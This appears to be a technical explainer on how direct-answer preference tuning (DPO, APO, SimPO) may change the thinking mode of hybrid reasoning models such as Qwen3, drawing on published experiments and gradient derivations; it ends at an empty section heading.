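# Side effects of non-reasoning preference data on hybrid reasoning models

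## Hybrid reasoning models and direct-answer preference data

A hybrid reasoning model is a language model that can answer in two modes with a single set of weights. In thinking mode, it writes out its reasoning, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, before answering. In direct mode, it answers immediately. The user or the software around the model picks the mode for each request, since thinking takes extra time and money and many requests do not need it.

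Suppose an engineer downloads such a model and wants it to sound friendlier and follow instructions more closely. She trains it with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the usual method for this, on a public dataset of chat comparisons. Each prompt in the dataset comes with a preferred and a rejected answer, and none of the answers contains a reasoning trace. The model's chat replies improve. But when she switches thinking back on for a hard maths problem, the model generates its reasoning trace using the same weights that every training step changed.

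Nobody appears to have published this exact experiment with full measurements of the thinking mode before and after training. The nearest evidence comes from other kinds of training on direct answers, and from a few developers who preference-tuned hybrid models on mixed data. How far this evidence applies to the engineer's case depends on how the switch works and how each kind of training changes the weights.

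Without thinking, a hybrid model can score much lower on some tasks and about the same on others. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives scores for both modes of Alibaba's largest hybrid model. On AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, the model scored 85.7 with thinking and 40.1 without. On Arena-Hard, a test of chat quality, it scored 95.6 with thinking and 96.1 without. Testing a tuned model only on chat could therefore miss serious damage to its reasoning.

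### How the switch works

A language model extends a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, giving each possible next token a probability that depends on all the tokens before it. A chat template is a small program that turns a conversation into such a text, adding markers where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The mode switch changes only this text.

*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) shows the two versions for one of the small Qwen3 models, using the prompt "Write a poem about the ocean." Both versions are described below.

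| Source of the text | Thinking mode | Direct mode |
|---|---|---|
| Template | A marker that opens the user's turn, the prompt, a marker that closes the turn | The same |
| Template | A marker that opens the assistant's turn | The same |
| Template | Nothing more | An opening think tag, a blank line, a closing think tag, a blank line |
| Model | An opening think tag, the reasoning, a closing think tag | Nothing |
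| Model | The poem | The poem |

An empty think block is an opening and a closing think tag with nothing between them. In direct mode, the model generates its first token after the closing tag, where it has been trained to produce an answer. In thinking mode, it generates its first token right after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, where training has made an opening think tag by far the most likely next token.

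In symbols, let $x$ be the prompt, $z$ a reasoning trace, $y$ an answer, $\varnothing$ the empty think block and $\pi_\theta$ the model with weights $\theta$. Thinking mode draws a trace and then an answer, with probability

$$\pi_\theta(z \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x, z),$$

while direct mode draws an answer with probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x, \varnothing)$. The same $\theta$ appears in all three terms. Training that changes the last one can change the other two, and nothing in the model's architecture prevents it.

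Qwen3 also has a softer switch. A user can type /think or /no_think in a message, and the model should follow the last flag in the conversation. With /no_think alone, the model has to write the empty block itself, as it learned to in training, whereas the template setting inserts the block regardless of training.

Qwen3 has no such guarantee in thinking mode. According to Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025), the template lets the model decide whether to think when thinking is on. The template for QwQ, Qwen's earlier reasoning model, wrote the opening think tag into every reply, but that only starts the trace, and the model can still close it immediately.

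### How a model gets two modes

The Qwen team trained its two largest hybrid models in four stages after pretraining, and the first two stages trained only thinking. In the first, the team fine-tuned the models on maths, code, logic and science problems with long reasoning traces, most of them from QwQ. It dropped problems that an ordinary chat model could solve without reasoning. In the second, it used reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems with checkable answers, which raised the larger model's AIME 2024 score from 70.1 to 85.1 in 170 steps.

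The team added direct mode in the third stage, which it calls thinking mode fusion, by fine-tuning the model further on a mixture of examples with and without reasoning traces. For the thinking examples, the team had the model solve the first-stage problems again and kept the good solutions, so that the extra training would not undo the gains from reinforcement learning. For the direct examples, it collected answers across coding, mathematics, translation, creative writing, role-play and other tasks, and put an empty think block before each one. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* explains that the block keeps the format of all replies consistent and lets developers prevent thinking by inserting the block themselves. After fusion, the model could also answer from unfinished reasoning, which the team had not trained it to do, if a developer cut the reasoning off at a set length and inserted a sentence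 telling it to answer immediately.

The fourth stage of Qwen's training was reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task. Some rewards were for replies that people would prefer, and others were for obeying the mode flags and using the think tags properly. The engineer's DPO run has none of the second kind of reward, and no thinking examples to maintain the thinking mode.

Most experiments on hybrid models use the smaller Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, which were trained differently from the large ones. The Qwen team first trained them on the large models' outputs in both modes. Each small model then wrote replies in either mode, and the team trained it to match a large model's token probabilities more closely. This took about a tenth of the computing time of the four stages. Researchers therefore usually test a mode switch learned through distillation, and their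 results may not hold for the large models.

Hugging Face used a shorter training process for its 3-billion-parameter hybrid model, described in *SmolLM3* (2025). After a long phase of training on general reasoning text, it fine-tuned the model on 1 billion tokens in direct mode and 0.8 billion in thinking mode. It then preference-tuned both modes together, and both improved on an instruction-following test.

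### Three ways to train on answers

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given answers. At each position in an answer, training adjusts the weights to raise the probability that the model gives to the answer's next token. For an answer of $T$ tokens, training minimizes the loss $-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, where $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before position $t$. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide to building models like SmolLM3, describes SFT as a form of imitation. The model learns to copy the data and gets no signal about which of two answers is better.

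DPO supplies that signal. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from an older procedure with two steps: train a separate reward model on people's comparisons, then use reinforcement learning to maximise the reward, minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. They showed that the best solution to the second step has a known form, which lets one write the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities:

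$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Here $\pi_r$ is the best model for the reward $r$, and $Z(x)$ is a normalising sum that depends only on the prompt. It is far too large to compute. But the standard Bradley–Terry model of preferences makes the chance that a person prefers one answer depend only on the difference between the two rewards, and in the difference $Z(x)$ cancels. That leaves a loss one can compute without a reward model, and without sampling any text during training:

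$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)\big], \quad\text{where}\quad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

- $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of comparisons, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it.
- $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one.
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole answer, the product of its token probabilities.
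- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before DPO, normally the product of SFT.
- $\rho(y)$ is the ratio of the two probabilities: how many times likelier the answer $y$ is under the model in training than under the reference model.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly training penalises drift from the reference model.

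At the first step the two models are identical, so both ratios equal 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) \approx 0.69$. Suppose that training then raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 2 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 3. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss for this pair falls to $-\log \sigma(0.5) \approx 0.47$. Rafailov and colleagues also derived the gradient, which determines how each pair changes the weights. Each update raises the likelihood of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, and pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round have the most effect. In the original objective $\beta$ multiplies the penalty, so high values keep the model near the reference, though Hugging Face's description says low values do.

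In the engineer's data, $x$ is a prompt followed by an empty think block, or by no block if her software omits it, and $y_w$ and $y_l$ are plain answers. The loss therefore includes no tokens from a reasoning trace.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and a checking program or a reward model scores them. Training then makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. GRPO is called on-policy because the answers come from the current model or a very recent version of it, whereas DPO usually trains on a fixed file. A hybrid model trained with GRPO in direct mode can therefore happen to reason inside its visible answer, score well and be reinforced for it. This is part of what Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, call "thinking leakage". DPO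 on a fixed file of short chat answers gives the model no such opportunity.

### Why most preference data has no reasoning traces

Public preference datasets contain mostly direct answers largely because of their age. Rafailov and colleagues noted in 2023 that practitioners would rather reuse these datasets than collect new comparisons. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) examines five that appear most often in research papers and on dataset hubs: Tülu, ORPO, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and a set of code preferences. UltraFeedback dates from 2023, before companies began to sell reasoning models. When Hugging Face tuned SmolLM3, it used the Tülu 3 comparisons for direct mode but had to make its own for thinking mode.

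The usual ways of making comparisons do not require traces either. Human annotators compare the replies a chat user would see. Cheaper methods do without annotators. In one, a strong and a weak model answer the same prompt, and the strong model's answer counts as preferred. In another, the model to be trained writes several answers and a grader ranks them. T-pro 2.0, a Russian hybrid model, used the second method. According to *T-pro 2.0* (2025), its developers sampled 16 answers per prompt and paired the best with the worst. Of their 100,000 pairs, 90,000 came from general instructions and 10,000 from reasoning data. So even a team that makes its own data for a hybrid model may draw most of it from general instructions.

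Traces are also more expensive to produce. On problems from the AIME 2025 contest, Hugging Face measured a median length of about 2,000 tokens for SmolLM3's direct answers and 16,000 for its output in thinking mode. A developer who wants traces on both sides of each pair has to generate two of these longer outputs and then train on both. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that experiments with long traces were so much more expensive that the research institute Ai2 chose the prompt mix for its Olmo 3 models by testing on answers without traces. Ai2 also found few models with openly readable reasoning from which to build varied pairs.

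Some researchers choose to train in direct mode because they want better answers without the extra inference compute of thinking. Liu and Honavar list several recent papers that do this with reinforcement learning or distillation. *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026), a typical example, puts the empty think block before every reply in both training and testing.

Hugging Face wrote in its playbook that no preference data with reasoning traces existed when it developed SmolLM3 in the first half of 2025. It therefore generated more than 250,000 preference pairs, with Qwen3-32B as the strong model and Qwen3-0.6B as the weak one, both in thinking mode. Late in 2025, Ai2 also built a preference set with traces for Olmo 3, using general chat prompts as well as reasoning problems.

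The examples from 2026 serve narrower purposes. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) sampled traces for 64,000 prompts and kept only those that led to a correct answer, so that the comparisons would concern the quality of the reasoning. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) has 6,928 pairs from 433 programming problems. In each pair, the preferred trace is the one a model originally produced, and the rejected trace is a reconstruction that a model wrote after seeing the answer. Neither dataset would help an engineer who wants a friendlier assistant. She can now find or generate pairs with traces, but the familiar chat datasets, which contain direct answers, are still the easy choice.

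### Which models still combine both modes

For a while in 2025, the hybrid design seemed likely to be abandoned. Qwen released Qwen3 in April, but in July it announced that it would stop making hybrids and train separate direct-answer and thinking models to get "the best quality possible", as VentureBeat reported. Qwen released the thinking-only model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 on 30 July, one day after its direct-answer counterpart, and the programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507*, called the split a reversal. Hugging Face links the split to the difficulty of reinforcement learning on two modes at once. In its own trials, each mode needed a different length penalty, and joint training was unstable.

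Qwen has since gone back to hybrids. The model card in DeepInfra's *Qwen3.5 2B* lists both modes for the Qwen3.5 models, with direct mode as the default for the smallest version it describes. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used the exact chat templates of 25 open models to study how models mark their own messages. In October 2026, these templates included settings with and without thinking for Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6, Qwen3.8, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Google's Gemma 4 and GLM-4.7-Flash. Liu and Honavar also count models from NVIDIA and Kimi among the hybrids.

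Other developers put the two modes in separate models or offer no direct mode. Ai2 publishes Olmo 3 as separate Think and Instruct models. Li and colleagues show OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss and the newer GLM-5.3-Flash as having only a thinking mode. OpenAI and Anthropic let users of their commercial models choose among several levels of reasoning effort, rather than just on or off.

Some hybrid models switch between thinking and direct answers differently from Qwen3. For a direct answer, the GLM-4.7-Flash template supplies a closing think tag with no opening one, and ByteDance's Seed-OSS fills the think block with a sentence stating that the thinking budget is zero. In thinking mode, the Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 templates supply the opening think tag, which Qwen3's did not. Most experiments on direct-mode training use Qwen3, and a failure that begins with a missing opening tag may look different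 in Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6.

### What the tuning may change

When the engineer turns thinking back on, four things may have changed. The switch may no longer work properly, so that the model skips the trace, leaves it empty or never closes it. The model may still reason, but at shorter or greater length, and its answers may be less accurate. The trace may have lost monitorability, which is how well a reader can use it to predict or detect what the model does, even if the answers stay correct. Calibration, the match between the model's confidence and how often it is right, may also have shifted, so that answers given with 90 per cent confidence are right only 70 per cent of the time.

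## How separate the two modes are before tuning

Each of these four changes is a difference from the model the engineer downloaded, so she needs to know how that model behaved. She cannot assume that it kept its modes separate, because released hybrid models already do some reasoning in direct mode, and a hybrid model can fail to start thinking after the first turn of a conversation.

### Direct mode in a released model

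In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3-8B in both modes on MATH500 (500 competition problems), the harder AIME 2024, and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). For comparison, they also tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older chat model of similar size with no thinking mode. The table gives each model's accuracy and average output length.

| Test | Qwen3-8B, thinking | Qwen3-8B, direct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
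|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 92.8%, 4,384 tokens | 82.9%, 958 tokens | 59.9%, 703 tokens |
| AIME 2024 | 63.3%, 11,394 tokens | 24.0%, 4,062 tokens | 6.7%, 1,729 tokens |
| GPQA | 59.1%, 7,451 tokens | 47.9%, 1,365 tokens | 30.2%, 775 tokens |

On AIME 2024, turning thinking off cut Qwen3-8B's output by almost two-thirds and its accuracy from 63 to 24 per cent. But its direct answers were still more than twice as long as those of the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and some contained words typical of reasoning traces, such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively". Across all the AIME answers, Wang and colleagues counted 184 such words in Qwen3-8B's direct mode and none in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's output. In one case, Qwen3-8B began its solution after the empty think block, interrupted itself with "Wait — this is not correct", and finished with the wrong answer. It solved the same problem in thinking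 mode.

But such words are rare in direct mode. *Path-Lock Expert* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from largely the same group, reports counts for the smaller Qwen3-4B. On MATH500, the model averaged 0.12 of these words per answer in direct mode and 19.6 in thinking mode. On AIME 2024, the averages were 2.5 and 46.

*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* also reports that a second language model, gpt-oss-20b, judged 92 to 100 per cent of direct outputs from three Qwen3 models to contain "implicit reasoning", meaning reasoning in the visible answer after an empty think block. This is weaker evidence than it seems, partly because the paper's own example prompt asks the model to reason step by step, so a worked solution is what the user requested. *Path-Lock Expert* reprints the percentages but describes them as the judge's agreement on outputs that the word count had already flagged,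 which is a much narrower claim. It adds a useful control, in which the judge found no reasoning in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers. Those answers average 703 tokens on MATH500 and presumably contain worked steps too, so it is unclear what the judge was responding to.

The two models also differ in ways that complicate the comparison. Qwen3-8B is newer and stronger than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and was trained on different data, so it might write longer answers even if it had never been trained to reason.

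### What joint training does to each mode

To remove that difference, Wang and colleagues trained three models from the same Qwen2.5-7B base, using SFT on 80,000 maths examples each. They trained the first only on long reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, the second only on short solutions, and the third on a mixture of about five traces to four short solutions.

Sharing the weights barely reduced the thinking mode's accuracy. On MATH500 the hybrid scored 86.1 per cent with thinking and the thinking-only model scored 86.7, with outputs of similar length. On AIME 2024 the scores were 29.3 and 33.3, but that test has 30 problems, so the gap is little more than one problem. The hybrid was also trained on only a little over half as many traces as the thinking-only model.

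Direct mode changed far more than thinking mode. The direct-only model averaged 430 tokens on MATH500 and used no reflective words. In direct mode, the hybrid averaged 2,971 tokens and used 64,622 reflective words, compared with 105,655 in thinking mode. Its direct answers were much more accurate, at 77.4 per cent against 53.1. Users who want quick, cheap answers would see this change as interference, but it may not bother those who care more about accuracy.

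The direction of this effect is more certain than its size. Another hybrid in the same paper, trained on 80,000 examples in roughly the same proportion, averaged 1,086 tokens in direct mode, about a third as many as the first. The difference may be due to the starting model, which the paper gives as the base version of Qwen2.5-7B in one place and the instruct version in another. Both hybrids wrote much longer direct answers than the direct-only model.

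Wang and colleagues suggest that the direct mode suffers and the reasoning mode does not because the traces dominate training. A trace runs to thousands of tokens, each with its own term in the SFT loss, while a short solution supplies a few hundred. The model therefore learns to reason thoroughly but is worse at learning when to stop. They call this a plausible interpretation that they have not tested directly. It fits their finding that training on traces first and then on the mixture shortened the direct answers. With 20,000 examples, the average direct answer on MATH500 fell from 2,214 tokens to 871, but direct accuracy also fell, from 60 to 47 per cent. Larger training sets also helped, as did taking the traces and the short solutions from different questions.

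The thinking mode looks less robust when the proportions change. Wang and colleagues kept the total at 80,000 examples and raised the share of direct examples from a third to four-fifths, and thinking accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 31 to 21 per cent. Because each added direct example replaced a trace, the drop could be due to more direct examples or to fewer traces. Their experiments with smaller training sets help to separate these explanations. The table orders both sets of results for Qwen2.5-7B by number of traces, with example counts calculated from the stated totals and ratios.

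| Traces | Direct examples | MATH500, thinking | AIME 2024, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11,000 | 9,000 | 83.2% | 18.3% |
| 16,000 | 64,000 | 83.1% | 20.6% |
| 22,000 | 18,000 | 85.5% | 19.3% |
| 27,000 | 53,000 | 84.7% | 25.0% |
| 44,000 | 36,000 | 85.9% | 27.7% |
| 53,000 | 27,000 | 86.6% | 31.3% |

Accuracy follows the number of traces fairly closely, and the number of direct examples seems to matter little. The model in the second row was trained on seven times as many direct examples as the one in the first and was about as accurate. Llama 3.1 8B shows a similar pattern. Most of the apparent harm from direct examples therefore seems to come from having too few traces.

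Cao, Zhang and Bloem (2026) avoided this problem by keeping the number of traces constant in *Fusion Training for Mathematical Generalization in Large Language Models*, an ACL student workshop paper. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, which is already a hybrid, on 1,500 olympiad-level problems with traces and 375 to 6,000 school-level problems with short solutions after an empty think block. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights frozen. They also varied the order, putting traces first, putting short solutions first, or interleaving the two.

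Averaged over the three orders, thinking accuracy was 22.4 per cent with 375 direct examples and 19.9 per cent with 6,000. The average length of direct answers fell from 363 to 262 as the number of direct examples increased. Cao and colleagues therefore agree with Wang and colleagues that a larger share of traces lengthens direct answers, but they also found that adding direct examples lowers thinking accuracy, which Wang and colleagues did not. Across all 21 combinations of ratio and order, models that did better in direct mode tended to do worse in thinking mode, with a correlation of −0.58.

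The loss is small and uneven. A difference of 2.5 points on 375 test problems is about nine problems, and the lowest average, 18.9 per cent, came with 3,000 direct examples rather than 6,000. The test also stopped every thinking-mode output at 5,120 tokens. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-4B averaged more than 11,000 tokens on AIME 2024, so the limit probably cut many traces short. That would explain why the model solved only a fifth of these problems, which the researchers had chosen because a larger model nearly always solves them. The test therefore shows a drop in accuracy on a short thinking budget, and accuracy without the limit might have changed differently.

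Training on the traces first comes closest to the engineer's situation, because training then ended on direct answers alone. With 1,500 examples of each kind, this order gave the lowest thinking accuracy of the three, 18.6 per cent, but the model still did better than before any fine-tuning. The earlier traces may have hidden some damage from the direct answers. The engineer's data has no traces that could hide such damage, and DPO changes the weights differently from SFT.

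Hugging Face found the modes more separate in its early work on SmolLM3. It fine-tuned the base model on direct examples, on thinking examples and on both together, and most test scores in each mode were similar with or without the other mode's data, a result it calls a "split brain". The combined data did help on a coding test and an instruction-following test. These comparisons used only test scores, whereas Wang and colleagues found the clearest overlap in the length and wording of direct answers. Later in SmolLM3's development, extra training on reasoning text before SFT also raised direct-mode scores on reasoning tests by about four to six points.

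### How little separates the modes

The reasoning that direct mode leaves out is still easy to elicit. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mid-Think*, noticed that reasoning models tend to open their traces with the same word, often "Okay". They measured how much attention Qwen3-8B gives each earlier token, meaning how heavily it draws on that token as it generates new ones. The opening "Okay" received the most attention in thinking mode, and the blank line after the closing think tag received the most in direct mode.

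Attention weights alone do not show that a token causes anything, so the researchers also changed the prompts. On AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, Qwen3-8B scored 21.3 per cent in direct mode and 71.6 per cent in thinking mode. Keeping the empty think block and adding only "Okay" after it raised the score to 55.3 per cent and the number of reflective words in the output from 447 to 19,360. Removing the think tags and starting the answer with "Okay" raised the score to 72.7 per cent, about the same as in thinking mode. The trigger word seems to come from the training data, since in another model, whose traces begin with "We need", the word "We" received the most attention.

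This matters for direct-answer tuning, which trains the first word after the empty think block. If many of the engineer's preferred answers begin with "Okay", she may be making a reasoning trigger more likely in direct mode. Yang and colleagues did not test that; their evidence comes from prompts. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning in direct mode moves the boundary between the modes.

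### Switching during a conversation

All the results so far come from single questions. In a chat, a user may turn thinking on after two quick answers, and the model then has to follow the new setting with its direct replies still in the conversation. The Qwen team trained for this by inserting several /think and /no_think flags at random into longer dialogues.

SmolLM3's first hybrid version had no such training. In an earlier project, Hugging Face had found that a base model trained only on single-turn reasoning did not learn to reason over several turns. So it built a test modelled on ThinkFollow, an internal Qwen evaluation. It took conversations from Multi-IF, a multi-turn instruction-following benchmark, and added flags to the user's messages to turn reasoning on or off. A program then checked whether the switch had worked by looking at whether each reply's think block was empty, but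 did not check whether the answer was right.

Hugging Face said the early model was "failing abysmally" to turn thinking on beyond the first turn, although its scores on the usual tests had looked fine. To fix this, Hugging Face made a dataset called IFThink. It took single instructions from the Tülu 3 data and had Qwen3-32B add further instructions to make three-turn exchanges, then generate a reasoning trace for each turn. After these conversations were added to the SFT mixture, the model switched modes consistently from turn to turn, which Hugging Face calls a dramatic improvement.

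The failure came from a gap in the training data, before any preference tuning. If the engineer didn't try a long conversation until after tuning, she could easily mistake the same fault for a side effect of DPO. She could also miss a real side effect. Many chat datasets contain conversations of several turns, and every reply in hers would be direct. If that weakened the switch only in later turns, testing on single maths problems wouldn't reveal it.

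### Choosing a baseline

Published scores are a poor substitute for testing the downloaded model. *Path-Lock Expert* gives two sets of results for the unmodified Qwen3-4B on AIME 2024. Its direct answers average 12,506 tokens in one set and 4,636 in the other, although accuracy differs by less than three points. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* likewise reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 59.9 per cent on MATH500 in one table and 75.4 per cent in another. Differences of this size could hide a real effect of tuning. The engineer would need to run the original and the tuned model herself, in both modes, with the same template, sampling settings and output limit. Even the template's blank line may matter, because Qwen3-8B attends to it heavily.

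Longer direct answers don't by themselves show that a model's thinking mode has leaked into its direct mode, because a model can also learn to work at length in its ordinary answers. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a later version of Qwen3-4B, was released without a thinking mode, so it has no second mode to leak from. *Path-Lock Expert* reports that it averaged 9,932 tokens per answer on the AIME 2024 problems, with about two reflective words in each, and got 63 per cent right. On GPQA it averaged only 445 tokens.

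If the engineer's model writes 4,000 tokens per direct answer on AIME before tuning and 8,000 afterwards, it may have begun to use its thinking behaviour in direct mode, learned from the preferred answers to explain more, or started repeating itself. Accuracy in direct mode would help her rule out repetition, but she couldn't infer from any of these explanations whether the thinking mode still works. In Wang and colleagues' controlled experiment, the hybrid's direct answers were seven times as long as the direct-only model's, while its thinking mode was nearly as good as that of a model trained only to think.

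## What a preference loss changes when both answers are direct

The engineer's DPO run can affect the thinking mode in two ways. Its loss may include the tokens that select a mode, such as the empty think block, and every update changes weights that both modes share. We can derive algebraically when a loss acts directly on the block, but the size of the effect through shared weights has to be measured. The closest measurements come from ordinary chat models.

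### The gradient of one pair

For a single pair, the gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derived is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta c\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big], \quad c = \sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_l) - \beta\log\rho(y_w)\big).$$

Training moves the weights against the gradient, which pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected one down with equal strength, $\beta c$. The value of $c$ is 0.5 at the first step and $\sigma(-0.5) \approx 0.38$ in the earlier example, where the preferred answer had risen by 2 and the rejected one had fallen by 3 with $\beta = 0.1$.

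An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the loss pushes every token in the preferred answer by $+\beta c$ and every token in the rejected answer by $-\beta c$. A think tag therefore gets the same weight as the word that made an annotator prefer the answer. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) writes out this gradient and notes that the same $\beta$ multiplies every token's term.

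### Why a shared opening cancels

Suppose that both answers begin with the empty think block $\varnothing$, followed by the text a user would read, $a_w$ or $a_l$. The log-ratio of each whole answer is then the log-ratio of the block plus that of the remaining text, given the block. In the difference between the two answers, the block drops out:

$$\log\rho(y_w) - \log\rho(y_l) = \big[\log\rho(\varnothing) + \log\rho(a_w)\big] - \big[\log\rho(\varnothing) + \log\rho(a_l)\big] = \log\rho(a_w) - \log\rho(a_l).$$

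For example, suppose the block has a log-probability of −2.0 under the reference model and −0.5 under the model in training, so the probability of skipping the reasoning has risen from 14 to 61 per cent. This adds 1.5 to the log-ratio of each answer. If the log-probability of the remaining text has again changed by +2 and −3, the whole answers have log-ratios of 3.5 and −1.5. Their difference is 5 and the loss is 0.47, the same as if the block's probability had not changed or had fallen.

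Plain DPO therefore does not teach the model to write the block or correct drift in the block's probability. The reference model is supposed to keep the trained model close to its starting point, but the loss compares the two models only on the difference between the answers' log-probabilities, which does not change when both shift by the same amount.

SFT on the preferred answer has no such subtraction. Its loss contains $-\log \pi_\theta(\varnothing \mid x)$, which falls from 2.0 under the reference model to 0.5 after the drift, so SFT would push the model toward the change that leaves the DPO loss unaffected. On a thinking-mode prompt, SFT trains the model to leave its trace empty, and researchers have measured traces disappearing under fine-tuning on direct answers.

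Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) derived the same cancellation in *TAB-PO* while training models to extract structured records from text, where the preferred and rejected outputs share most of their formatting and differ in a few labels. Their derivation also shows that tokens cancel only up to the first difference between the answers. After that point, even identical tokens follow different text, so their gradients need not match. If the two answers contained different reasoning traces, the opening think tag would cancel, but the closing one generally would not.

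### Losses that do act on the block

Many DPO variants add a term that raises the preferred answer's likelihood. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) lists four of them: CPO, DPOP, RRHF and SLiC-HF. Such a term amounts to SFT on the preferred answer, so if that answer includes the empty block, the term trains the model to write the block.

DPOP applies its extra term only when the preferred answer has become less likely than it was under the reference model. Here, a more likely block can keep the term off even when the text after it has become less likely. For example, if the block's log-probability has risen by 1.5 and that of the text after it has fallen by 1, the whole answer is still up by 0.5, so DPOP doesn't apply the term.

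Losses that weight tokens individually can also prevent the cancellation. *GAW-PO* (2026) reduces the penalty on tokens in the rejected answer where it seems to interfere with the preferred behaviour. If it reduced the weight on the rejected answer's block to 0.2 and left the preferred answer's at 1, the block would get a net upward push of 0.8.

Anchored Preference Optimization (APO) needs a closer look, partly because Hugging Face chose it for SmolLM3. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, designed it to control whether each answer's own likelihood goes up or down. With $r_w = \beta\log\rho(y_w)$ and $r_l = \beta\log\rho(y_l)$, its two main versions are

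$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma(r_w) - \sigma(r_w - r_l).$$

APO-zero raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. APO-down lowers both, but lowers the rejected answer's more. The slope of $\sigma$ at $u$ is $\delta(u) = \sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$, which peaks at 0.25 when $u = 0$ and shrinks as $u$ moves away from 0 in either direction. APO-zero therefore pushes the preferred answer's tokens up with weight $\beta\delta(r_w)$ and the rejected answer's tokens down with weight $\beta\delta(r_l)$. For a block that appears in both answers, the net weight is the difference between these two.

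The table lists the push on each part of the answers, calculated from the formulas and given in multiples of $\beta$. The rows marked "later" use the numbers from the example above: +1.5 for the block, +2 and −3 for the remaining text, and $\beta = 0.1$.

| Loss | Empty block | Rest of preferred answer | Rest of rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, first step | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| DPO, later | 0 | +0.3775 | −0.3775 |
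| APO-zero, first step | 0 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| APO-zero, later | −0.0061 | +0.2425 | −0.2486 |
| APO-down, first step | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| APO-down, later | −0.2425 | −0.0075 | −0.2350 |

APO-zero comes close to DPO but has the small advantage of holding the block loosely in place, whereas DPO does not correct drift. In this example, APO-zero would push the block up slightly if it had not drifted, and it pushes the block down after a drift of +1.5. The two effects balance at a drift of +0.5.

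APO-down pushes down the probability of the empty think block in every pair, about as hard as it pushes down that of the rejected text. This could make a model less likely to skip its reasoning when thinking is on. It could also weaken Qwen3's /no_think flag, which depends on the model writing the empty block.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on several datasets and found that APO-down worked best when the preferred answers were generally worse than the model's own. They estimate that models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote about 80 per cent of the preferred answers in UltraFeedback. For an engineer training a recent hybrid model on an old chat dataset, their advice would therefore favour APO-down, the loss with the strongest direct effect on the block.

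Length-normalised losses divide each answer's log-probability by its number of tokens. SimPO, the best-known example, also drops the reference model. The push on each token of the empty block is then proportional to $1/|y_w| - 1/|y_l|$, where $|y|$ is an answer's length. If the preferred answer has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 100, this is $0.005 - 0.01 = -0.005$, so the loss pushes each token of the block down as hard as it pushes each later token of the preferred answer up. Automatic judges tend to favour longer answers, so on data they labelled, SimPO would push the empty block down more often than up.

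The cancellation also fails when only one answer contains reasoning. An engineer could create such pairs by accident, for example by generating the preferred answers with thinking off and taking the rejected ones from a reasoning model's logs. Both answers would open with a think tag, which cancels. At the next token, the preferred answer moves towards closing the block, while the rejected answer begins to reason. DPO would then train the model to close the block and would lower the probability of every token in the rejected trace, possibly thousands of them. If the preferred answer contained the reasoning instead, DPO would train the model to think.

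### Where the marker ends up

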